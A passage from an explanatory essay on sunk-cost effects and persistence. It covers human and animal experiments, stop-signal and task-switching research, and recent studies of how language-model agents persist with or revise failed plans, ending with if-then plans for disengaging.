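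Arkes and Blumer's best-known questionnaire also suggests that responsibility is only part of the explanation. People imagined running an airline that had nearly finished developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 people, 41 (85%) would have spent the last $1 million to finish it. Of 60 people told that the company hadn't started and could develop the plane for $1 million, only 10 (17%) would have done so.

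Other people answered the same questions about a company they had no part in. 37 of 58 (64%) would have finished the plane, while only 2 of 37 (5%) would have started it. Being in charge made people more willing to continue, but most of those with no decision of their own to defend would also have continued.

### Mice, rats and people in a queue

If people persist because they hate to look wasteful or wrong, other animals shouldn't show the same effect. As late as 2012, *Sunk costs account for rats’ decisions on an intertemporal foraging task* (Wikenheiser and Redish) described the evidence from other species as mixed at best. In 2018, Sweis and colleagues compared mice, rats and people on similar tasks, as described in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*. People had 30 minutes to collect short video clips, and a download bar showed how long each wait would be. Mice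 and rats waited for food in the same way. All three could give up partway through a wait and move on to the next offer.

The test compares waits with the same time left but different times already spent. If ten seconds remain, someone who has waited twenty seconds should be no more likely to stay than someone who has waited five. According to *Mice learn to avoid regret*, all three species are sensitive to the time they have spent.

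*Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* found the effect mainly when animals or people had accepted offers that were bad deals by their own usual standards. The human evidence is limited because people seldom quit. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that, in later versions of the task, participants quit only 0.7% of the waits they approached, and only 62 of 296 people quit at all in their first session.

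The comparison can also produce an apparent sunk-cost effect where there is none. Suppose that in half its waits a mouse is keen on the food and has a 90% chance of staying through each five seconds. In the other half it is less keen, and the chance is 50%. Time already spent doesn't change these chances. The mouse will stay to the end of 70% of five-second waits. But in fifteen-second waits, it will have abandoned most of those it was less keen on by the ten-second mark, so it will stay for the last five seconds in about 81% of those that remain. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to know how much the mouse wanted the food each time.

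### Losses, excuses or being nearly done

Arkes and Blumer also explain sunk-cost effects with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that a loss of x causes √x units of pain, and that a football fan would get 4 units of pleasure from a game. Travelling there through a blizzard would be as bad as losing 16, which causes √16 = 4 units of pain. If his ticket was free, going and staying at home both leave him at 0, so he has no preference. If he paid 9 for the ticket, staying at home leaves him at −√9 = −3, while going leaves him at 4 − √(16 + 9) = −1, so he goes.

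The example depends on the pain levelling off as losses grow, and on the fan counting the ticket and the blizzard as one loss. This explanation doesn't require the fan to be personally responsible for the purchase, but it predicts that the amount paid should matter. The results for the theatre customers who paid $13 and $8 don't support that prediction. People often call the explanation loss aversion, but strictly that term means that losses hurt more than equal gains please.

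Money already spent may also make people more hopeful. When Arkes and Blumer asked about the plane's chance of success, people who imagined having almost finished it gave an average of 41%, and people who hadn't started gave 34%. But in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some people the exact chance of success, and those people still showed the sunk cost effect, so it doesn't require inflated hopes.

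People might also want to finish the plane because it is nearly done. Having less work left cannot by itself explain the preference, because finishing the old plane and developing the new one both required $1 million. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes a pigeon experiment that rules out this explanation more directly. The pigeons had learned that a green light required 30 pecks for food and a red light only 10. After pecking at green 10 times, they could peck it another 20 times or switch to red and peck 10 times. They generally stayed with green, although switching would have brought food after fewer pecks.

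But the pigeons had also done a third of the work on green and none on red. The nearly finished plane had more money invested in it, but it was also further along. Someone with ten seconds left to wait has completed two-thirds of the wait if they have waited twenty seconds, but only a third if they have waited five. In each case, the fraction completed rises with the amount invested, so any of these results could come from the momentum that Aenugu and O'Doherty describe.

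Other experiments separate progress from past investment. The TV dinners and the lottery involved no project to complete, so the fraction done can't explain those choices. In the token game with sets of different sizes, players kept whatever they had collected, so fear of wasting it is an unlikely reason for favouring the most advanced set. An experimenter could compare the two influences directly by describing two planes that have each cost $9 million so far and need another $1 million. One would be 90% finished, and the other only half finished after a costly false start. If people were equally willing to complete both, the money already spent would matter more than the progress.

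## Interrupting an action already under way

A person can decide to give up a goal and still carry on towards it for a moment. A courier who has just switched to depot B, for example, may still be in the outside lane heading for depot A. Experiments on simple movements show that stopping is a separate action that a person has to start and that takes time to finish.

### A race between going and stopping

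In the stop-signal task, a person presses a left or right key as soon as an arrow appears. On about a quarter of trials, the experimenter replaces the arrow a moment later with a signal such as a cross, and the person has to hold back the key press.

In 1984, the psychologists Logan and Cowan proposed that a signal to stop starts a stopping process, which races against the process producing the response. If the stopping process finishes first, the person doesn't respond. Otherwise, the response runs to completion. They applied the theory to thoughts as well as movements, and held that noticing one's own error could start the stopping process as an outside signal could.

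Suppose she would press the key 450 ms (thousandths of a second) after the arrow appears, and stopping takes her 220 ms. If the signal comes at 200 ms, stopping finishes at 420 ms and she doesn't press. If it comes at 250 ms, stopping finishes at 470 ms, 20 ms too late. Any signal after 230 ms comes too late to stop her, even though at 230 ms the key press is still more than a fifth of a second away.

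Her response times vary, so this deadline does too. The table is based on an assumed even spread of response times between 300 and 600 ms. She fails to stop whenever her response time is shorter than the signal's delay plus 220 ms.

| Signal comes at | Stopping finishes at | Presses she fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 300 ms | 0% |
| 155 ms | 375 ms | 25% |
| 230 ms | 450 ms | 50% |
| 305 ms | 525 ms | 75% |
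| 380 ms | 600 ms | 100% |

*The Point of No Return* (Logan, 2015) cites Bartlett's 1958 description of commitment that increases gradually until a point where it becomes irrevocable. In the race model, commitment doesn't have to increase gradually within a single trial, because each signal either comes in time or doesn't. The percentages in the table rise gradually, much as Bartlett described, only when many trials are combined.

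A successful stop can't be timed directly because it leaves no response to measure. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends adjusting the delay before the stop signal after every stop trial, often in steps of 50 ms. The delay goes up when the person stops and down when she fails, until she fails about half the time. Stopping then finishes at about her median response time, so her stopping time is roughly that median minus the delay, which in the example is 450 − 230 = 220 ms.

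This estimate assumes that every signal starts the stopping process. But people sometimes press the key even when the signal appears together with the arrow, which suggests that stopping never began. These "trigger failures" make the estimate too high. If one signal in six failed to start the process, the delay in the example would settle at 200 ms, and the estimated stopping time would be 250 ms instead of 220. Someone who seems slow to stop may therefore be failing to start the process on some trials.

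The model also assumes that going and stopping don't affect each other. If so, the presses people fail to stop should be faster than usual, because only fast ones finish before the stopping process. With the signal at 230 ms, they would average 375 ms, against 450 ms for ordinary presses. If they are slower than ordinary presses, Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating a stopping time. *Stopping eyes and hands* and *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* both report evidence against independence. If the two processes share limited capacity, people may be slower to stop an action that demands a lot of attention, which the simple race model doesn't allow for.

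People can also make stopping easier by acting more slowly. If the person in the example waited an extra 100 ms before every press, a signal at 230 ms would come too late to stop only one press in six, instead of half of them. Experimenters tell participants not to wait because it distorts the measurements. Outside the laboratory, someone who expects to change her mind might do well to wait.

### How late a movement can be cancelled

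The arrow tells people when to act, but people start many movements without a cue. More than a second before such a movement, electrical activity over the motor areas of the brain begins to build up slowly, a pattern known as the readiness potential. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested whether people could still cancel a movement after this build-up had begun.

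*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of the team's work, describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people each chose when to press a floor button with one foot. They won a point for pressing it while a light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red. In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used brain recordings from that stage to train a program to predict movements, and in the next two stages the program turned the light red whenever it predicted one. A sensor on the calf showed when the muscles became active.

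People pressed the button before the light changed in about two-thirds of trials when the timing was random, but in only a third when the program controlled it. In the later stages, they pressed after the light turned red in about 20% of trials. In another 15%, they began to move but stopped before pressing. In the remaining trials, the light turned red and they showed no sign of moving.

When the light turned red more than 200 ms before the muscles became active, people hardly ever moved. If it turned red later, they couldn't avoid starting to move, but they could sometimes stop before pressing the button. People can therefore still stop a movement after the readiness potential has begun.

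The trials without movement are harder to interpret, because the program could have made a false prediction. To check this, the researchers had the program make its prediction silently in 40% of trials and leave the light green. Many silent predictions came more than 200 ms before a movement, so the program could detect some movements that early. The researchers also found a second electrical sign of preparation in the trials without movement, but not after the random signals of the first stage. So in at least some of these trials, people had probably begun to prepare a movement and cancelled it.

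The 200 ms boundary is approximate. The change from trials in which people could stop to those in which they couldn't was gradual, and the deadline probably varied between movements. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett, using a different method, put the point of no return about 130 ms before the action.

The race model explains the "point of no return" without assuming that the brain commits itself to the movement at that moment. If a person needs 200 ms to see the red light and cancel, a light that changes 150 ms before she moves is too late, whether or not her brain committed itself 200 ms before the movement. The experiment measures only how late the signal can come, so its results can't show whether such a commitment occurs.

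Some devices act on early brain signals to save their users time. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* warns against triggering critical actions this way, because the user could have reconsidered in the time saved.

### Switching to another task

Changing course usually means stopping one action and starting another. In a typical task-switching experiment, a person sees a letter and a digit together, such as G7. In one task she says whether the digit is odd or even, and in the other she says whether the letter is a vowel or a consonant. She responds more slowly just after changing tasks than when she repeats one.

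Psychologists call this delay a switch cost, and it is only one part of the switching cost c in the courier's inequality. Suppose she takes 600 ms when she repeats a task and 800 ms when she changes, so her switch cost is 200 ms. If a second's warning before each change reduced her time to 700 ms, preparation would halve her switch cost, leaving a residual cost of 100 ms. Switch costs of 100 to 200 ms are common, but there is no standard figure. According to *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?*, researchers don't agree on what counts as a task switch, and the size of the cost depends on the method.

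Allport and colleagues argued in 1994 that the delay in switching tasks comes from the old task, whose mental settings persist and interfere with the new one. Part of their evidence came from colour words printed in a different colour, such as the word "red" in green ink. Reading the word is easier than naming the ink, yet people lost more time when they switched to reading. If the delay came only from preparing the new task, it should have been longer for the harder task. Carry-over explains the result because people have to suppress reading to name the ink, and some of that suppression remains when they switch back.

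Rogers and Monsell argued in 1995 that much of the delay is time spent preparing for the new task. The delay shrank when people knew a switch was coming and could rely on a long enough gap before it. When the length of the gap varied unpredictably, a longer gap didn't help in the same way. If the old settings simply faded with time, a longer gap should have helped whether or not people could predict it.

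Switching tasks still impaired performance after a gap of more than a second. Rogers and Monsell suggested that people can't finish preparing until the first item of the new task appears, but lingering interference from the old task would also explain the result. The two causes can operate together, but they call for different remedies. Advance notice helps a person prepare, while a break between tasks helps only if the mental settings for the old task fade.

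People also seem to dislike mental adjustments within a single task. Ileri Tayar and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred settings where they had to switch less often between focused and relaxed attention, as drivers do when traffic changes. But people weighed this preference against other demands, such as the amount of distracting information.

### Going back to what was interrupted

Someone who stops a task and turns to another may still go back to the first. In 1928, Maria Ovsiankina reported that people tended to resume interrupted tasks without being asked, a tendency now called the Ovsiankina effect. The better-known Zeigarnik effect, published a year earlier, is that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. Kurt Lewin, who taught both researchers, explained both effects by proposing that an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person fulfils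 it.

In *Interruption, recall and resumption*, Ghibellini and Meier (2025) found that people resumed interrupted tasks 67% of the time on average across 21 publications. Across 38 publications, people recalled 0.99 unfinished tasks for every finished one, so they did not generally remember unfinished tasks better.

Zeigarnik's averaging method helps explain why the memory effect once looked so large. She divided the number of unfinished tasks each person recalled by the number of finished ones, then averaged these ratios. If one person recalls six unfinished tasks and two finished ones, and another recalls two unfinished and six finished, together they recall eight of each. But their ratios are 3 and 0.33, which average 1.67. In Zeigarnik's data, the ratio falls from 1.90 to 1.61 when it is calculated from the group's average recall of each kind of task.

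The tendency to resume an interrupted task is more reliable, though resumption rates ranged from 36% in one publication to 100% in another. In the largest study, 875 people playing an online game were interrupted by a message reporting a network problem and told to wait for a minute. About 74% went back to the game. In other experiments, people resumed less often if they knew beforehand that they would be paid for taking part, or if the alternative task was similar to the interrupted one. A similar task may partly satisfy the same goal.

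One small study suggests that people can resume a task without remembering it. Some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely impairs memory, went back to a puzzle that they couldn't recall starting. However, they had twenty minutes to fill, and the experimenter admitted that his manner or remarks might have prompted them.

Boredom could also account for part of the 67%. Ghibellini and Meier compare this figure with a chance rate of 50%, but it isn't clear why people with free time should have an even chance of picking up a puzzle. A better comparison group would be people who had the same puzzle in front of them but had never started it. If far fewer of them chose to do it, having started would explain the difference.

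### From fractions of a second to days

At 60 miles an hour, the courier travels only about 5 metres in the 200 ms her brain needs to cancel a movement. That delay hardly matters when the turn-off is half a mile, or 30 seconds, ahead. But the race still shows how to find the last useful moment for a decision, which is the time of the action minus the time needed to stop it. If she needs ten seconds to brake and cross two lanes, she must decide at least ten seconds before the turn-off. If depot A needs two days' notice to cancel a Friday slot, she must decide by Wednesday.

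Another difference is that a key press goes ahead unless something stops it, whereas a three-day delivery ends if the courier doesn't set off on the second morning. To explain why she keeps to the plan, we need to explain why she sets off again, so experiments on resuming tasks are more relevant than those on stopping movements. *Ovsiankina's Great Relief* applies the resumption effect on this longer scale, to people who do unfinished work at the weekend. But they may work because of a Monday deadline, even if they feel no pull to finish. Some long plans do continue without further decisions, such as a daily collection that the courier has booked and has to cancel if she wants it to stop.

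The time people lose when switching tasks in the laboratory is also too small to explain much persistence by itself. Someone who switches a hundred times a day and loses 200 ms each time will lose 20 seconds in total. Returning to a real project can take much longer. *Interruption science as a research field* cites findings that people take up to 25 minutes to resume interrupted activities and never resume about a quarter of them. But those 25 minutes may include phone calls and other work, so they don't measure the mental effort of switching.

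*Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias* (Molinaro, Lidayan and Collins, 2025) tested more directly whether this effort makes people keep their goals. Sixty-seven people chose between competing goals in a task that rewarded switching. The goals came in pairs, and both goals in a pair used the same rule for choosing actions, so a person could change goals with or without changing rules.

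The participants kept their goals too long, and when they did switch, they preferred a goal with the same rule. Those who preferred this more strongly also slowed down more when they had to change rules. This links slower responses to the choice between goals, and it suggests that part of the apparent commitment bonus comes from the mental effort of switching. But the results are preliminary, and a preference about where to switch doesn't explain why people stay. Molinaro and colleagues planned a further experiment to test whether people persist more when the alternatives use different rules, as they should if the effort of changing rules matters.

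*Goals as dynamical attractors* offers a different explanation, a model in which persistence and switching costs have a common source. Activity for the current goal sustains itself and inhibits activity for its rivals, while a slower signal builds up with progress. Switching costs arise because a new goal has to overcome the current goal's activity. In such a model, the same activity produces both persistence and the delay in switching, so a correlation between them, like the one Molinaro and colleagues found, wouldn't show that people persist to avoid the delay.

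## Persistence and revision in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, each time sending it a text that contains the task, any plan, the actions so far and their results. The model replies with the next action, and the program carries it out and adds the action and its result to the text for the next call. The agent has nothing between these steps comparable to the brain activity for a goal that can sustain itself from one moment to the next. The model itself normally stays the same throughout.

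The plan is therefore stored in the text. Suppose such an agent drives the courier's van and has written "deliver to A, then collect the return load". If someone deletes that line, the agent may still go to A, but only if the rest of the text makes A look like the right choice. Much like Leonard Shelby in *Memento*, the agent has to read its notes and decide what to do about them every time.

The effect of an earlier choice is easier to isolate in a language-model agent than in a person, because a researcher can restore the agent to the same moment as often as she likes and change one line of its text. No experimenter can put a second person in exactly the first one's situation. An agent that issues one action per call also has to choose again each time, so less of its persistence can come from an action already in motion.

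### Repeating a failed step

Language models learn to continue text, so they may repeat what the text already contains. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gumaan on small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models were more likely to make a failed tool call again when the text included that call and its error message than when it included neither. Changing only the recorded result made little difference, so the models seem to have copied the call largely regardless of its result.

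When Gumaan let the agents carry on with their tasks, those that retried without any record of the failed step repeated it most often, and they succeeded no more often than the others. An agent can therefore repeat a mistake simply because it would make the same choice afresh and has no record that it failed. Commitment momentum covers only the mistakes an agent repeats because the text contains them.

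Pakhomov and colleagues tested larger models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, on tasks such as filling in a weekly meal plan. They took 319 moments when an agent had entered a wrong value, restored each one exactly, and varied only the text. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that the agent then got right.

| What the text contained | Recovery |
|---|---|
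| The agent's error, unedited | 50.1% |
| The error and a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The error and a note giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| The correct value, as if the agent had entered it | 43.7% |

In the last row, the weekly plan still held the wrong value. If the agents had simply copied what they could see, showing them the right value should have helped. They may have persisted because they used the text as a list of what remained to be done and didn't return to an entry marked as finished. But this doesn't explain almost two-thirds of the loss, which fell on other entries.

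Unlike the false entry, the note was true, came from the user, and made clear that something was still wrong. Pakhomov and colleagues cite evidence that older models notice an error more often when it is presented as the user's than as their own. If that holds for newer models, the note helped partly because it appeared to come from the user.

In a second experiment, the agents used simulated everyday apps. After an agent changed a database, the researchers varied whether the text reported success or failure and, separately, whether the database contained the change. The table shows how often the agents completed the whole task.

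| | Text reports success | Text reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change is present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

False reports of success and failure both did harm. An agent that wrongly treats a step as complete may continue with work that depends on it, much as the simulated pilot continued its defensive attack because of an outdated count, while one that wrongly treats a step as failed may repeat it. When the step had added a row to the database, claude-sonnet-5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

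However, the agents must often have noticed the state of the database as well as the text, because after a report of success they repeated the request in 53% of runs when the change was missing and in only 10% when it was present. Pakhomov and colleagues ran the same test on six more models. In all eight models except gpt-4o-mini, the effect of the report clearly depended on whether it was true.

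### Funding a failing division

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapts Staw's investment exercise for a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and reports 6,500 trials in four studies. In the first study, the model worked alone. It gave $10 million to one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done over five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two.

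After bad results, the model gave the division it had chosen an average of $4.65 million, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the first choice. The model therefore gave a failing division slightly less when it had made the choice itself, whereas Staw's students gave more when they were responsible.

This is close to the comparison with a second courier, but the researchers also told the responsible model that its job depended on sound judgement, which may have made it more careful. The exercise is also well known, so o4-mini may have learned from its training text that reinvesting is the mistake to avoid.

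In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who proposed either to reinvest in the original division or to move the money to the other one. Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 26% of cases, but that figure includes support for moving the money away. The model supported only 28 of the 1,000 proposals to reinvest, and none of the 500 that followed bad results.

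The other results are odd because they contradict the first study, where the model gave most of the money to successful divisions. Here, after the original division had done well, the model supported reinvesting in it only 5.6% of the time and moving the money away 85.8% of the time. After bad results, it supported moving the money only 12.6% of the time. If the figures count advice to keep funding the original division, three of the four make sense, but the 5.6% still doesn't. Until someone explains the pattern, the study adds little beyond the zero, which fits either reading.

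In every run of the third study, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages after bad results, then divided the money. Escalation occurred in 46.2% of runs when one agent was a vice-president who made the decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were peers deciding together. Barkett and colleagues suggest that seeking consensus may reinforce a poor decision. For example, each agent might treat the other's agreement as a further reason to continue.

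The difference is large, but the amounts of money behind it are unclear. The paper's average shares for one division under the two arrangements are identical to the escalation rates, and they can't average to the 48.7% it reports for all runs. The study also had no agent deliberating alone for three rounds, so it doesn't show whether adding a second agent caused more escalation than longer deliberation would have.

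In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive with a personal stake in a failing division. He had championed the division for more than twenty years, held stock options tied to it, feared for his job and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, the model gave this division 68.95% of $50 million, and in 97.45% of runs it gave at least 60%.

These incentives could make persistence sensible for the executive, though not for the company. Suppose each million dollars invested adds $0.9 million to the failing division's value or $1.2 million to the other's. The company should fund the other division. But if the executive's options give him 1% of any increase in the failing division's value and nothing from the other, he gains $9,000 for each million he puts into the failing one. This gain belongs in V(A), the value of continuing. He would have the same reason to continue if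 he had received the options yesterday and had never backed the division.

Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an equal split. They did not compare it with the result for an executive who had the same options but no history, or the same history but no options. The instructions also presented the executive as a leader confronting sunk costs, so the model may simply have played the role convincingly. The study shows that a detailed role can lead a model to fund a failing division, but not that the model did so because of an earlier choice of its own.

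### Language models and the fishing nets

The fishing-net task gives a better measure of over-persistence because it already accounts for what a player loses by switching. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) ran a text version of the task 40 times on each of five models. They measured persistence bias as in the human experiment, so an ideal player, who switches as soon as switching is the better choice, would score 0.

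| | Persistence bias | Nets filled | Picked the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

GPT-5 persisted more than people and filled about two fewer nets, a loss of 5%. When it switched, it chose about as well as people, so switching too late probably explains most of the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persisted most of all. It switched once in each of ten runs and never in the other thirty, too rarely for the researchers to calculate a bias.

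Gemini and Qwen3 had slightly smaller biases than people, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Qwen3 still filled far fewer nets than people did, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent persists too much. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, switched too early, but it also often gave answers that weren't among the options, so its behaviour looks more erratic than open-minded.

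Part of the human bias may reflect the mental effort of switching. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-5, which only had to name a different animal to switch. It might still have benefited from requiring a margin before switching, to allow for its own errors in judging the offers, as a planner with noisy estimates would.

In the researchers' main experiment, players chose which of six potions to brew and tried to discover the recipes. People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both did so 93% of the time. GPT-5 had usually found a recipe that worked, and 87% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 7% of Claude's. A later model, GPT-5.4, played through a web page, as people had, and also tended to repeat potions and ingredients whether or not they worked.

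Cutting the text to the last 12 of 188 turns hardly changed which potions the models chose, so they don't seem to need a long record to persist. But those 12 turns still contain plenty of earlier choices to copy. A stronger test would remove all of an agent's earlier choices while leaving it in the same situation, for example with a half-full net.

A pause consistently made people more willing to change course on the restaurant grid, but asking models to reason step by step in the potion game had mixed effects. With reasoning, Gemini repeated its previous choice 30% of the time instead of 53%, and Qwen3 did so 69% of the time instead of 94%, while GPT-5's rate rose from 93% to 98%. Reasoning gives a model a chance to reconsider, but the model may instead use it to work out how to continue.

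### How far ahead to commit

An agent can also issue many actions in one call. It then can't reconsider until they finish or one fails, so the length of the plan partly determines how long it must wait. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, using mazes of nine rooms where the agent knew which room held a coin but not how the rooms were connected.

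The experiment compared two policies. Conservative agents planned only as far as their observations allowed, then called the model again. Aggressive agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned only when a move failed. The models were Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Some aggressive agents also received statistics about the mazes, for example that one room lay directly east of another 86% of the time. The table gives averages across 100 mazes and all three models. The agents found the coin almost every time.

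| | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The best policy depends on how much harm a failed action does. Without statistics, aggressive planning saved about 0.6 calls per maze but added 2.8 failures, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from each failure, beyond the call needed to replan, is outweighed by saving a fifth of a call. With statistics, it saved 1.8 calls and added 1.5 failures, so it is worthwhile if that harm is outweighed by saving about 1.2 calls. A wrong click on a website might meet that standard, but a spoiled laboratory sample probably wouldn't.

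Huang and colleagues told the models which policy to follow, so these results show the effects of each policy but not how far ahead the models would commit on their own. In another version, agents began aggressively and became conservative after a set number of failures. This switch reduced failures with almost no extra calls when the model wrote the plan directly.

In other agents, the model described the maze in a formal language and a separate program worked out the route. Some of these agents failed to revise what they had written. With DeepSeek-Flash, the conservative agent averaged 1.59 failed attempts per maze, 1.52 of them because the description gave the wrong location for the agent. Typically the model had copied the starting room instead of updating the agent's location. Such an agent was planning sensibly from a false statement about where it was, though an observer might call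 it stubborn.

General statistics could also override what an agent had seen, even though the correct information was in the text. When Gemini-3-Flash was given these statistics, its moves that contradicted a known connection rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per maze. In some cases it again claimed that a likely connection existed after observing that it didn't.

### Plans that agents don't follow

Agents can also commit too little. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B write a plan and then act one step at a time, with the plan still in their input. On three tests, covering household tasks, web browsing and software repair, the models carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order in only 12% to 45% of runs. On a fourth test, also of web browsing, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs.

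In the household tasks, the models followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable, because a longer plan gives an agent more chances to skip a step. If DeepSeek had been equally likely to follow each step regardless of the plan's length, its rate would have fallen from 37% to about 24%, close to the 21% that Oota and colleagues found. On the same assumption, Gemma's rate would have fallen from 50% to about 36%, but it fell to 5%. Something else must have made Gemma, at least, less likely to follow each step of a longer plan, or the tasks that needed longer plans were harder.

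The measurements are also rough. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly about whether the agent had followed its plan, and the automatic checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Leaving a plan is also sometimes the right choice, since an agent that finds the mug on the table has no reason to search the cupboards.

Success rates are more informative. Oota and colleagues compared these agents with others in which the program enforced the plan, either keeping it fixed or allowing the remaining steps to be revised after each step. The table shows the share of household tasks that each type of agent completed.

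| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44% | 54% | 11% |
| Plan in the text only | 48% | 54% | 15% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| Enforced plan, open to revision | 63% | 66% | 55% |

Putting a plan in the text made little difference. Enforcing the plan helped Gemma greatly, DeepSeek somewhat and Qwen hardly at all. All three models did best when they could revise it. The advantage of revision didn't extend to the other tests, where the fixed plan did better in five of the nine combinations of test and model and the revisable plan did better in four. Some of these differences were too small to matter.

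A method that carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best result produced a much larger gain for DeepSeek on the household tasks, from 48% to 92%. Because the method gives the agent extra attempts, this gain is poor evidence for the value of following a single plan.

These agents drifted from plans in their text, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing potions it failed to brew. Recent actions in an agent's text may influence it more than the intentions stated there. That would explain both results, but the models and tasks were different, and no experiment has yet compared the two influences in the same agent.

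### Replanning after a failure

An agent that detects that its plan has failed can still revise it badly. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested gpt-5-nano, claude-haiku-4.5 and gemini-flash-2.5 on live websites. When an agent couldn't complete part of its plan, the model assessed whether the plan was still usable, then either continued from the last successful part or wrote a new plan. Aghzal and colleagues report that one round of this process substantially improved the agents' success. Some of that improvement may have come just from having a second attempt.

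The revised plans were less like those based on human experts' annotations. When gpt-5-nano wrote its plans in a formal planning language, the revised plans exactly matched 59.0% of the human steps, down from 67.7%, and omitted 14.5%, up from 2.2%. This needn't mean the plans were worse, since a good revision can leave out steps the agent has already completed.

The agents replanned only if another call to a language model classified part of the plan as failed. If that call wrongly reported success, the agent would move to the next part without considering a new plan. A better planner wouldn't help in that case, because nothing would prompt it to replan.

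## Deciding in advance when to reconsider

Whoever makes a plan can decide in advance what will prompt the agent to reconsider it. If the courier rethinks her destination at every junction, she spends the day thinking, and the clerk at depot A can't count on her. If she never rethinks it, she will drive to A even if it has burned down. A general rule about when to reconsider, Bratman's policy-based approach, can avoid both problems, but only if it has a good trigger.

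### A time, an event or a rate of progress

The trigger should be easier to check than the plan itself. The courier could reconsider at a set time, after a named event such as a message that A has closed, or when her progress falls below a threshold.

| Trigger | What she must watch | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set time | The clock | Anything that happens between checks, until the next one | Checks when nothing has changed |
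| Named event | Signs of that event | Events she didn't list, or that nobody reports | Attention, and responses to false reports |
| Threshold on progress | Her position against her schedule | Better alternatives, and trouble that hasn't slowed her yet | Measuring progress, and checks after brief delays |

With a set time, she has to decide how often to check. Suppose each check loses her 0.5 units. Problems arise about once in ten hours of driving, and each loses her 2.5 units an hour until she notices it. If she checks every T hours, a problem goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so she loses

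0.5 / T + 0.1 × 2.5 × T / 2

units an hour. This comes to 0.625 if she checks every hour or every four hours, and to 0.5 if she checks every two hours, which is the best interval. If problems arose four times as often, she should check every hour.

If the courier names an event that will make her reconsider, she can ignore the question until it happens, but watching for it takes some attention. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe an experiment in which people had to repeat aloud the material they were attending to. Those who had planned to respond to a particular event did this less well than those who had only set a goal. The courier can't list every event that might matter, so she should start with those that would spoil many later steps, such as losing the key to the lock-up.

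A threshold on progress alerts the driver even to problems she didn't foresee, since a flood, a puncture and a wrong turning all make her late. If ten minutes of slow driving is enough to trigger a review, she will reconsider her plan at every set of roadworks, but by the time she is an hour late she may have passed the last convenient place to turn.

### If-then plans for giving up

Psychologists call a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" an implementation intention. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) tested whether such plans help people abandon an approach that is going badly, comparing a plan to switch approaches with a plan to stop and think.

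In their first study, 183 people at the University of Hamburg took what they believed was a general knowledge test. Each person chose one of three strategies, which put one, two or three questions on each screen. They then had to justify the choice in writing, because this makes people more reluctant to give it up. One group started the test straight away. The other three groups first told themselves that they would only work with the best strategy. One of these groups also planned to switch strategy if they received disappointing feedback, and another planned to think about how the strategy had been going.

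The program fixed the scores in advance, so the strategies made no difference to them. Everyone gained points on half of the first ten screens. On the next ten, some people gained points on nine screens and others on only one. The program then told them that their result for the first ten screens was between poor and moderate, and let them change strategy. The table shows how many did.

| | After a decline | After an improvement |
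|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| Plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Plan to think | 70% | 35% |

The goal alone had almost no effect. The plan to switch multiplied the odds of changing strategy by 2.45, and after a decline the plan to think multiplied them by 3.82. (Odds exaggerate the difference in numbers: 58% is only about one and a half times 39%.)

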